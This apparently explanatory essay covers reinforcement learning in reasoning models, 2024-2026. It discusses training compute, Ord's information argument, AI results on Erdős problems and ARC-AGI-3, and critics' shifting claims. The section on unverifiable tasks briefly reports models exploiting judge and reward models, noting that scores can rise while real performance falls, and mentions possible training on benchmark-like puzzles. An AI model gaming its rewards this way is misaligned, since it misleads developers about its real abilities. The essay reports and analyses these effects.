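Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this analysis but argues that there is too little data to support a figure like 10,000. That figure comes from a few points on graphs that originally had no numbers on the compute axis, although Ord found a later version with relative values. The exchange rate also depends on the training method. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, accuracy rose more than twice as steeply with ScaleRL as with GRPO, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

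Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, also found that newer models can reach the same score with fewer tokens and at lower cost. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, at roughly a third of the cost. Answers can also get shorter during a single model's training. When Meta penalized Muse Spark for long thinking, the model first improved by writing more, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved again by writing more.

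### How much of the training compute goes to reinforcement learning

The early gains required little spending. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's advantage over GPT-4o to a better method rather than to much more training compute. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was "enough to get huge gains", and that companies were moving towards spending hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* quotes him and estimates the compute for several models.

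| Model | Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | below 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | below 1% | Epoch AI, from NVIDIA's GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | GPU-hours, in Khatri and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| xAI's Grok 4 | about 100% | Ord's reading of an xAI chart |

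The two DeepSeek figures are hard to reconcile. The training cost that DeepSeek later published implies 147,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and R1 together, or about 5.5% of pretraining, so 20% is probably too high. Measured in calculations performed, the share may be lower still, because processors spend more time waiting during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes processors reach 5% to 20% of their maximum speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pretraining.

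The lowest figures also understate what a new frontier model needs. Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron were first trained on chains of thought written by o3-mini and R1, so other companies had already done much of the necessary reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute determines how much the next increase adds to the total. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by about 9%. If the two use equal amounts, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and Epoch AI predicted that such jumps every few months could continue for only about a year. After that, growth would slow to the rate for training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year. Ord expected perhaps another jump or two beyond GPT-5 before further scaling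 of reinforcement learning would substantially increase total training compute.

Models kept improving in 2026, but developers also improved their pretraining, so this is a poor test of Ord's forecast. Meta says its new pretraining method reaches the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. OpenAI's earlier progress may be a better test. SemiAnalysis, a firm of industry analysts, claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, which would mean that 18 months of progress came from training after pretraining. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* reports that the company also improved its coding model without changing the base model, but is training its next, much larger model from scratch with ten times more total compute.

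Outsiders can't settle the question with the information that companies publish. OpenAI has disclosed the ratio of training compute between o1 and o3 but not the absolute amounts. Leading companies usually keep their training curves confidential and rarely say how long their training attempts are. Even a complete account of the final run would understate the compute used in development, since most research and development compute at three companies that Epoch AI examined went to other work.

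### One bit for a long attempt

Ord offers a possible reason for the high price in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, the model gets a correct answer to compare with its prediction at every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes up to 16 bits of information, but context makes most tokens fairly predictable, so Ord estimates that a typical one provides about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward, the model gets one result for the whole attempt. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

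H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, and about 0.08 bits when p is 1%. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 1 bit, while pretraining on 10,000 tokens of text provides about 30,000. For a task that takes a million tokens, the difference grows to about 3 million to one.

These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Much of the information in web text is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, whereas whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task. The model also generates the attempts itself, so the reward applies to things it actually does. Cheng and colleagues cite work that identifies training on the model's own output, called on-policy data, as a major reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning.

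A small amount of information can also be enough if the model only has to choose between methods it already knows. Cheng and colleagues sorted a base model's answers by strategy and found an average of about three strategies per question. Choosing one of three takes less than 2 bits. Learning thousands of unfamiliar facts would take far more, so the information argument is a stronger objection to replacing pretraining than to using reinforcement learning after it. The argument may also help explain why DeepSeek's smaller models improved much more from distillation, which gave them a target at every token of R1's solutions, than from reinforcement learning.

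Developers can try to give a model more information per attempt, for example by awarding partial credit or grading each step. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. In experiments, partial credit got the DELTA model to start learning, but Havrilla and colleagues gained nothing from rewarding individual steps.

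Ord suspects that, because the signal is thin, models will become very good at the tasks they train on and improve less on others. Muse Spark's gains on new tasks are evidence against this, but Cheng and colleagues' results are mixed. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. On BoxNet, a reasoning task unlike the training problems, the Qwen model's score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts.

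If skills transfer this unevenly, developers will need suitable training tasks in many more fields, and they may run out of these tasks before they run out of compute. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that reliable rewards are much harder to obtain for creative writing, open-ended questions and long interactions with other software than for mathematics and code.

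## Research mathematics, unfamiliar games and unverifiable tasks in 2026

In 2026, the leading companies' models solved problems that nobody had solved before and succeeded at games that nobody had played. They should have failed at both if language models can only interpolate between things they have seen. It is less clear how well reasoning models do when no program can check their work.

### An open problem in geometry

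In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly distance 1 apart when there are n points in the plane. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that a longer distance becomes the unit. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point deep inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. If √65 becomes the new unit, there are about 8n pairs. Larger grids allow distances with even more such partners, which gives

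n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so this is only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most mathematicians agreed.

In *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, OpenAI (2026) announced that they had been wrong. An unreleased reasoning model had found arrangements with at least

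n^(1 + δ)

pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014. That sounds tiny, but because δ doesn't shrink, these arrangements eventually overtake Erdős's.

Erdős's construction depends on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries. It then showed that the systems it needed exist, using theory that number theorists knew well. They were surprised that this theory applied to distances in the plane. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

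The result refutes the strict claim that models can only retrieve solutions, because there was no solution to retrieve. The literature was even misleading, since most experts believed the conjecture.

The weaker claim that models recombine known techniques fits the proof well, but it also fits Erdős's construction, since the Gaussian integers were more than a century old when he used them. If recombining means using a tool from one field in another where nobody expected it to work, it is a large part of what mathematicians do. The number theorist Arul Shankar credited current models with "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians behind the companion paper, was more reserved, giving "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had improved anyone's understanding of discrete geometry.

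### From one problem to 4,000

OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, so this one success is weak evidence of how often such a model succeeds. Later releases are more informative. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results by an internal version of its next major model, Astra. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000, or $200 per problem. The lowest estimate for o3's high-compute run on ARC was $3,400 per puzzle.

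On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9%. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so OpenAI's staff evidently did not have to guide the model through each proof.

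One result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on a vertical line at 1/2. For more than a century, nobody could prove that even a narrow strip to the left of the line at 1 was free of zeros. The model proved that there are none to the right of 7/8 and supplied a computer-checked proof in Lean. About 60% of the 372 groups of results came with Lean proofs, according to 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a Chinese survey of the release. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis.

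OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it, as Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). LeCun's argument about compounding errors predicts such slips, but it also predicts that long proofs should almost never be right, and the Lean proofs show that many were. The Lean proofs are weaker evidence that a model can correct itself unaided, because a model writing in Lean can use the checker's error messages.

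*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that the models are not mainly good at finding counterexamples, as someone might suspect because the geometry result was one. A counterexample can come from trying many candidates and testing each one, which needs less insight than a general proof.

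A rough search of the October release by 机器之心 supports the same conclusion. It found words such as "disproof" or "counterexample" in the summaries of about 50 of the 372 groups, or 13%. The gap between a fifth and a quarter is too small to show that AI depends less on counterexamples than people do, but there is no sign that it depends on them more. Some of the results in djbinder's count came from people with heavy AI assistance, so not all of them show what a model can do alone.

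### Games without instructions

Mathematics has an enormous literature, so a critic can always suspect that a model had seen something similar. ARC Prize designed its third benchmark to reduce this problem. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games that ARC Prize's own studio created for the benchmark. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones.

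Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each completed level it is

(h / a)²

where a is the model's number of actions and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level. There is a small bonus for beating the human figure. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets 25% for that level. Thinking is free, but trying things at random is expensive. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Suppose a model matches the human figure on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on level 3 and never finishes level 4. Its score for the game is

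(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 25%

In March 2026, the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that these slightly newer models did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. In the 160 recorded games and chains of thought it studied, the models repeatedly mistook the new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, then wasted actions on rules that didn't apply. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push shapes into place, and it never recovered from its mistake. These failures are close to what the interpolation critique predicts.

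In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The adapter changes what the model retains between moves. A game can take hundreds of moves, and each is a separate request to the model. In the standard setup, the model can keep notes from one move to the next but loses the hidden reasoning behind its earlier moves. The adapter uses OpenAI's own software to carry that reasoning forward and to compress it when the conversation gets long. It gives the model no information about the games.

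| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. Without the adapter, the score rose steeply with reasoning effort, except that Astra scored higher with reasoning switched off than with a little. This may be because a model with hidden reasoning switched off reasons in its visible reply, which the standard setup preserves. In any case, much of Astra's difficulty in the standard setup was keeping track of what it had worked out.

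The 62.7% is the fairer comparison with the spring scores, because those models had no adapter either. The 99.9% is arguably the better measure of whether Astra can learn a new game, since the people who set the baseline could remember their own thoughts. At its highest effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost much more than the human players did, at about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus a bonus for finishing.

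Astra's notes also resemble the search for short programs that Chollet proposed as a remedy in 2019. Astra used an algebraic shorthand to write down each game's rules and to plan, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote search programs and planners for individual games. The distinction between explicit and implicit search is less useful here, because the model wrote the search program that runs outside it.

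### Training on similar puzzles

These results count against the interpolation critique only if the games were really new to Astra. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a company could prepare a model for this kind of benchmark without seeing the secret test. The company could have the model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. With millions of such puzzles, almost any test puzzle would be close to one from training.

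ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses the same color code, but the prompt did not mention ARC or say which color each digit in the grids stood for. This is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC puzzles, but weaker evidence that it included millions of imitations, because the puzzles and their colors have been on the web since 2019.

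ARC Prize designed the secret games in its third benchmark to differ from the public ones. That makes it harder to prepare for them, but outsiders can't rule out that Astra was trained on large numbers of invented games. Even so, such training would have to teach a general method for working out unfamiliar rules, because memorized solutions would be of little use. Whether that counts as interpolation depends on how the term is defined, as it did with ARC-AGI-1.

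*ARC-AGI-3* also reports that, as of March 2026, the latest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, the puzzles that o3 had largely solved in 2024. It uses "base models" slightly more loosely than elsewhere, to include models that answer without reasoning first. If the claim is right, years of larger models and more text have not replaced what reasoning training added. This is one of the better arguments for treating reasoning models as more than a continuation of pretraining. It doesn't show that the training gave them entirely new abilities, because a base model that fails a puzzle on a single attempt might solve it in a thousand.

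### Tasks that no program can check

ARC Prize offers an explanation of where reasoning models succeed. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, they can automate any field that meets two conditions:

- The base model knows enough about the field.
- The field provides an exact measure of whether an answer is correct.

Strictly, the claim is that the two conditions are sufficient, not that both are necessary. But the paper also argues that the models' reasoning is tied to their knowledge in a way that human reasoning is not, and that the models have limited ability to cover new fields. On that reading, progress should be fast in mathematics and programming and slow almost everywhere else.

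Astra's results on the games count against the first condition. ARC Prize had removed as much outside knowledge from the games as it could, yet within months of the paper a model was playing them more efficiently than people. The results fit the second condition better, because a game shows when the player has completed a level.

Research mathematics fits the second condition less well than it appears to, because a proof can't be checked against an answer key. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Lean can check a proof exactly, but only after someone has translated the argument into it. For the ten results in August, the model found the arguments, people turned them into manuscripts with its help, and the model then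 wrote the Lean proofs. It therefore did not need Lean's checks to find the arguments, although Lean may have been used in its training.

Developers can also replace the exact check with an approximate one. Yang and colleagues describe using a language model as a judge, often with a rubric that lists the criteria a good answer should meet. They also describe rewarding a model based on its own confidence or on agreement among its answers. These rewards work for essays and open-ended questions, but they are easier to exploit, and errors can reinforce themselves.

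The simplest example of the danger is rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. Suppose it answers a question eight times, giving the same wrong answer five times and the right answer three times. If the reward is 1 for matching the majority and 0 otherwise, GRPO gives each wrong attempt an advantage of +0.77 and each right one −1.29, so training makes the model more confident in its mistake. When the majority is usually right, the same method improves accuracy, but it does so by sharpening, which makes the model's most common answers even more common.

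A rubric or a judge adds some outside information, but a model can learn to exploit either one, as DeepSeek found with its helpfulness reward model. The risk grows if the model, the judge and the source of new tasks all adapt to one another. Yang and colleagues warn that scores in such a loop can keep rising while performance measured by independent standards stagnates or falls.

Protein design would be an intermediate case. A laboratory can test whether a protein designed by a model binds to its target, but this takes far longer than running a program. A single training step in the DELTA experiment used 768 attempts, so a laboratory would have to test 768 proteins for each update to match it. Such a field could technically meet the second condition and still be hard to train on directly.

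Choosing which experiment to run looks even less verifiable, because there is no answer key for good judgment. But if developers can score the outcome of a research project, they can reward good outcomes without knowing which choices led to them, just as RLVR rewards correct answers without grading the steps in the chain of thought. The second condition would then apply only to the result, not to every decision.

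### Separating reinforcement learning from everything else

None of these results shows how much reinforcement learning contributed. In the small-model experiments, researchers could compare a model before and after training with everything else kept the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Much of the improvement over GPT-5.5 could come from a better base model or from better training problems. Companies have not published enough detail for anyone to separate these effects.

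Tools make it harder to tell how much of a result comes from the model itself. ARC Prize gave the models no tools in its official test in the spring, but it noted that a company could be running its own tools behind the interface. It also expects the best ideas from outside programs to be built into commercial models, as chain-of-thought prompting was. The work on the Riemann hypothesis also involved a human collaborator, and other systems divide their work among teams of agents.

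However the model was trained, the geometry proof is a counterexample to the claim that no system built around a language model can solve an open problem. OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose model with no special program to search through proof strategies. If so, there is little outside the model to credit. But the proof can't show that reinforcement learning gave the model an ability its base model lacked. Testing that would take many thousands of attempts by the base model. OpenAI measured how the success rate on the geometry problem changed with test-time compute, but that experiment varied how long a trained model thought without changing its training.

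## How critics and proponents described the gains, 2024 to 2026

Salvatore Sanfilippo, writing as antirez, accused critics of changing their terms after o1 "in the hope to look less wrong". Most of the critics published their views both before and after the gains, so anyone can check the accusation. Changing one's mind in response to evidence is reasonable, but presenting a new claim as the old one, or making a claim so loose that nothing could count against it, is moving the goalposts. The same standard applies to people who expected larger models and more text to be enough.

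### Marcus on scaling and symbols

In early 2025, Marcus argued in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that o1 and R1 had vindicated his 2022 essay, which predicted that adding data and computation to existing language models would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He had a good case, since developers had needed a new technique to keep making progress.

Marcus's argument was weaker when he counted R1 as a success for neurosymbolic AI, the combination of neural networks and explicit rules that he had recommended. His evidence was DeepSeek's "rule-based reward system". But DeepSeek used those rules only to check answers during training, and the finished model runs without them. If an answer checker made a system neurosymbolic, the term would also cover STaR, from 2022, and nearly every other model that learns from verifiable rewards. Sanfilippo examined R1 at about the same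 time and found no symbolic reasoning in it. Both men had the facts right, because Marcus was describing how R1 was trained and Sanfilippo was describing the finished model.

Marcus admitted that his 2022 essay had not anticipated how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research would search the web and write reports. He also pointed out that the new models had improved mainly in areas such as programming and mathematics, whereas GPT-4 had been better than GPT-3 at almost everything.

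Marcus did not want to abandon neural networks, though critics sometimes accuse him of it. In his 2018 paper, he wrote that there was no need to abandon deep learning, which he regarded as one tool among many. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* repeats a passage from 2025 in which he denied that deep learning was dead and expected that forms of it that work better with symbols might thrive. This is a good defense against the accusation, but it does not save his prediction that networks would fail outside the range of their training data. He applied that prediction to networks trained with reinforcement learning too in the 2018 paper, so he can't exempt reasoning models because of their training.

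The same post, from 2026, describes a robotics experiment at Tufts University. On a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi, a system with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best vision-language-action model, a relative of language models that controls robots. On a four-block version that was new to both kinds of system, the system with the planner succeeded 78% of the time and the other models always failed. This is good evidence for giving a robot a planner, but weaker evidence about reasoning models, because the comparison was with robot controllers. Marcus noted that the researchers had built their system for this one purpose.

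GPT-6 Astra was a better example for Marcus, because symbols were part of how it solved the problem. It had written compact symbolic rules for the games in ARC-AGI-3, and Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" after nearly a decade of campaigning for symbolic world models. But as far as outsiders know, a neural network wrote the rules as ordinary text. If so, Astra supports Marcus's view that symbols are useful, but also suggests that engineers may not have to build the symbolic part themselves. Marcus called his reaction very tentative and said the key question was how robust the ability was. He expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

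Marcus was more guarded about OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or only a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with no generality. This is a complaint about disclosure rather than a prediction, since those two possibilities cover almost every outcome. The complaint is mostly fair, because OpenAI had not explained how it trained the model or whether the model used Lean while working on the problems. Marcus also complained that nobody knew the failure rate, but the reported total of about 4,000 problems gives a rough idea of it.

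At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on how many of ten tasks AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. The list includes mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours and converting published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Both tasks look far closer to being achieved than they did in 2024, although ARC's games are much simpler than most commercial ones.

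### Chollet and the limits of fluid intelligence

Chollet changed his assessment on the day OpenAI announced o3. Willison (2024) quotes him saying that it showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models", and that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI. Two weeks later, in a remark Willison also quotes, Chollet qualified this by saying that ARC-AGI-1 was the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He said that failing it showed an almost total lack of this ability, but passing it showed only that a system had some.

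François Chollet did not change his mind about pretraining. In a 2025 talk reported in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he said that GPT-4.5 still scored only about 10% on the original puzzles despite its size. He credited the progress to test-time adaptation, in which a system changes its own state to deal with a new problem, and he counted writing a chain of thought as one form of this. He still thought AI would need to combine neural networks with a separate search for programs, and his company Ndea is trying to build such a system. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he again said that pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

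At the time of the talk, o3 scored 1% to 2% on ARC-AGI-2. By the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6%, according to ARC Prize (2025). So commercial reasoning models made a lot of progress on his harder puzzles without the kind of hybrid he had in mind, although ARC Prize suspected that training on similar puzzles had helped.

In the same review, ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, ranked reasoning systems "on par with the invention of LLMs" but said they were limited by their knowledge and by the need for checkable answers. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that the models still depended on task-specific training, but that this training now covered ways of reasoning as well as tasks. This extends the interpolation critique from tasks to ways of reasoning. On this view, a model can now solve a problem it has never seen, as long as it has practiced the kind of reasoning involved.

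Before launching its third benchmark, ARC Prize expected that an AI might solve the games but would need many more actions than a person. Astra usually needed fewer, and ARC Prize reported that its hypothesis had been wrong. It still did not call Astra AGI. It had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

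### LeCun, Graepel and the demand for search

LeCun has conceded the least. According to the notes to a December 2025 podcast, he said the industry's whole path to superintelligence, including synthetic data and "new tweaks on RL", was "just never going to work" (*EP20*, 2025). In April 2026, Brown University (2026) reported a talk in which he said the industry was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS".

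His objection to learning from text has not changed either. On November 30, 2026, ten days after Alpöge and Claude settled the Riemann hypothesis, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported his view that training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence. He had argued along these lines before o1, in a March 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, where he compared the text used to train a model with the much larger amount of information a four-year-old has taken in through sight. The proof doesn't refute his claim, which is about human-level intelligence in general. But many leading models now train on images as well as text, so the claim may not apply to them.

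In a mid-2026 interview, LeCun said that language models lack "any ability to really search for an answer" and called chain of thought a "very, very inefficient" way of getting them to approach reasoning (Gamble, *AI for the Real World*). The claim about inefficiency is easier to defend. On one ARC puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, according to ARC Prize's 2025 review. Inefficiency makes long chains expensive, but prices can fall. LeCun's argument about compounding errors implied that long chains would almost always be wrong at any price.

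In October 2026, LeCun praised an essay in MIT Technology Review by Thore Graepel, one of the main researchers behind AlphaGo. 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) describes the essay and the argument that followed. Graepel's main example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's policy network, trained on human games, estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a human expert would play the move. AlphaGo played it because its tree search found that it led to a better position. Graepel thinks a language model has only the equivalent of the policy network, and that a chain of thought makes it predict for longer without adding a separate mechanism for testing the predictions.

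The analogy with AlphaGo's policy network fits a base model better than a reasoning model. That network predicted human moves, much as a base model predicts human text, but reasoning models have also learned from whether their attempts succeeded. Anthony and colleagues' work on Hex showed that a network can learn some of what a search discovers, including moves it previously rated as unlikely.

Graepel also objects that a language model keeps no explicit record of what it believes, does not separate its knowledge from its reasoning, and often makes up its explanations afterwards. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that all of this is true of people. Graepel answered that people don't reason well unaided either, and do much better with pen and paper and a strict scientific method. Duvenaud said that one could then give language models similar tools.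 This is a strong reply because it suggests that the problems Graepel sees in the model could be addressed by the software around it.

Graepel later posed three tests: whether the models are reliable where nobody can verify the answer, whether they have produced a powerful new scientific theory, and whether people would let one choose their medical treatment. His opponent conceded that the models did not yet pass, but blamed current reinforcement learning methods rather than the architecture.

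Both men have a commercial interest in the answer, and OpenAI's staff have the opposite interest. Constantin (2026) reports in *Metis Reasoning* that Graepel launched a company that month to build auditable reasoning systems, with a white paper about problems that "no amount of scaling can solve". LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build models of the world that learn from video and other sensory data.

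Other reinforcement learning researchers want less dependence on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argue that systems that learn mainly from human text will inherit human mistakes. They expect the strongest systems to learn mostly from their own experience of acting in the world. On this view, the base model is a useful start but also a constraint, much as Yue and colleagues concluded from their experiments. Critics of reasoning models disagree sharply about the remedy, since LeCun wants as little reinforcement learning as possible.

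### Kambhampati and retrieval

In September 2024, Kambhampati's group distinguished o1-preview from earlier models, which it called approximate retrievers. But in July 2026, he told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models are language models with more specific training and "no extra magic". His working hypothesis is that they also perform approximate retrieval, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

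DeepSeek's R1 gave Subbarao Kambhampati good reason to stop treating reasoning models as fundamentally different from language models. But he now uses the term "retrieval" much more broadly. His group's main evidence that models relied on retrieval had been their failure on disguised planning problems. Some recent models solve most of these problems, and he still calls what they do retrieval.

In his account, a chain of thought works like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. The words add material to the model's context that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not they make sense as an argument. Quanta Magazine cites a study from Northeastern University and Berkeley in which 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, though a large share of steps did have an effect. It also cites a 2024 experiment at New York University in which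 rows of dots worked in place of written reasoning. Wei and colleagues had found dots useless in 2022, but they had only put the dots in a prompt, while the New York researchers trained models to use them.

Kambhampati also thinks that models usually don't learn the procedure behind a problem, but imitate examples of its steps up to a limit he calls the inference horizon. Newer models push this limit further out, which makes the claim hard to refute, but it still implies that every model has a limit. If a model could carry out a known procedure correctly at any length within its token limit, that would be good evidence that it had learned the procedure.

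Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the same magazine that Apple's puzzle results were "wrong" and came from a quirk of training in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem, but added that it would be interesting to revisit the results, so he does not seem to have had a rerun to cite. He also said that OpenAI's model reasoned as a human would when it solved Erdős's geometry problem, and that anyone could read its chain of thought. But OpenAI released only a summary, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so readers can't tell from it whether the original text was a coherent argument.

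Kambhampati said of the geometry proof, "We are in wondrous times." But he complains that researchers claim to understand how the models work before they do.

### New technology or the same one

Proponents also disagreed about whether reasoning models were a new paradigm. ARC Prize's review compared the invention and scaling of chains of thought to those of the transformer. In 2024, Akkaya of OpenAI called o1 a paradigm shift, while McAleese, also of OpenAI, called it just a language model.

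Sanfilippo based his case for continuity on R1's ordinary architecture and on R1-Zero's training without worked examples. He also cited the s1 paper, in which a model learned to write long chains of thought from 1,000 examples. He concluded that pretraining must already have given the models the internal representations they need for reasoning. The s1 result is weaker support than it seems, because a stronger reasoning model wrote the examples. It shows that a model can learn to imitate a reasoning model from little data once someone has trained the reasoning model.

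In *Lecture 5* of his 2026 course, Lambert explains the continuity with a comparison from LeCun, who in 2016 described machine learning as a cake. Learning from raw data is the cake itself, learning from labeled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. Lambert thinks modern language models fit this picture well. R1 certainly does, but Grok 4 does not, because its training was apparently split equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Lambert allows that reinforcement learning may now use too much computation to be called the cherry, but says the training process has kept the same structure.

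Reasoning models may be disappearing as a separate category. Lambert notes that DeepSeek built reasoning into its V3.2 model in December 2025 instead of releasing a separate reasoning model, and Alibaba's Qwen3 already let users switch reasoning on and off.

### The claims side by side

| | Before o1 | Later version | What would count against it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Neural networks fail outside the range of their training data, and scaling alone won't lead to AGI | Progress comes from adding symbols and rules, and may be limited to verifiable domains | Reliable work on open-ended tasks by a model without symbolic components, or success at the tasks in his bet |
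| Chollet | Language models have skills but can't adapt to new problems | Reasoning models have some fluid intelligence, limited by what they know and by the need for exact feedback | Quick learning in a field with little prior knowledge and no exact feedback |
| LeCun | Errors compound as answers get longer | Language models can't really search, chain of thought is inefficient, and text alone is not enough | Human-level intelligence in a model trained only on text, or cheap and reliable long-range planning by an autoregressive model |
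| Kambhampati | Language models retrieve plans and can't check them | Reasoning models still mostly retrieve, and their chains of thought need not mean anything | Correct execution of a procedure at any length within the token limit, whatever the names of the objects |
| Proponents of scaling | Larger models and more text will be enough | More computation of several kinds will be enough | Gains that stop even though developers keep adding all of these kinds |

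### Who moved the goalposts

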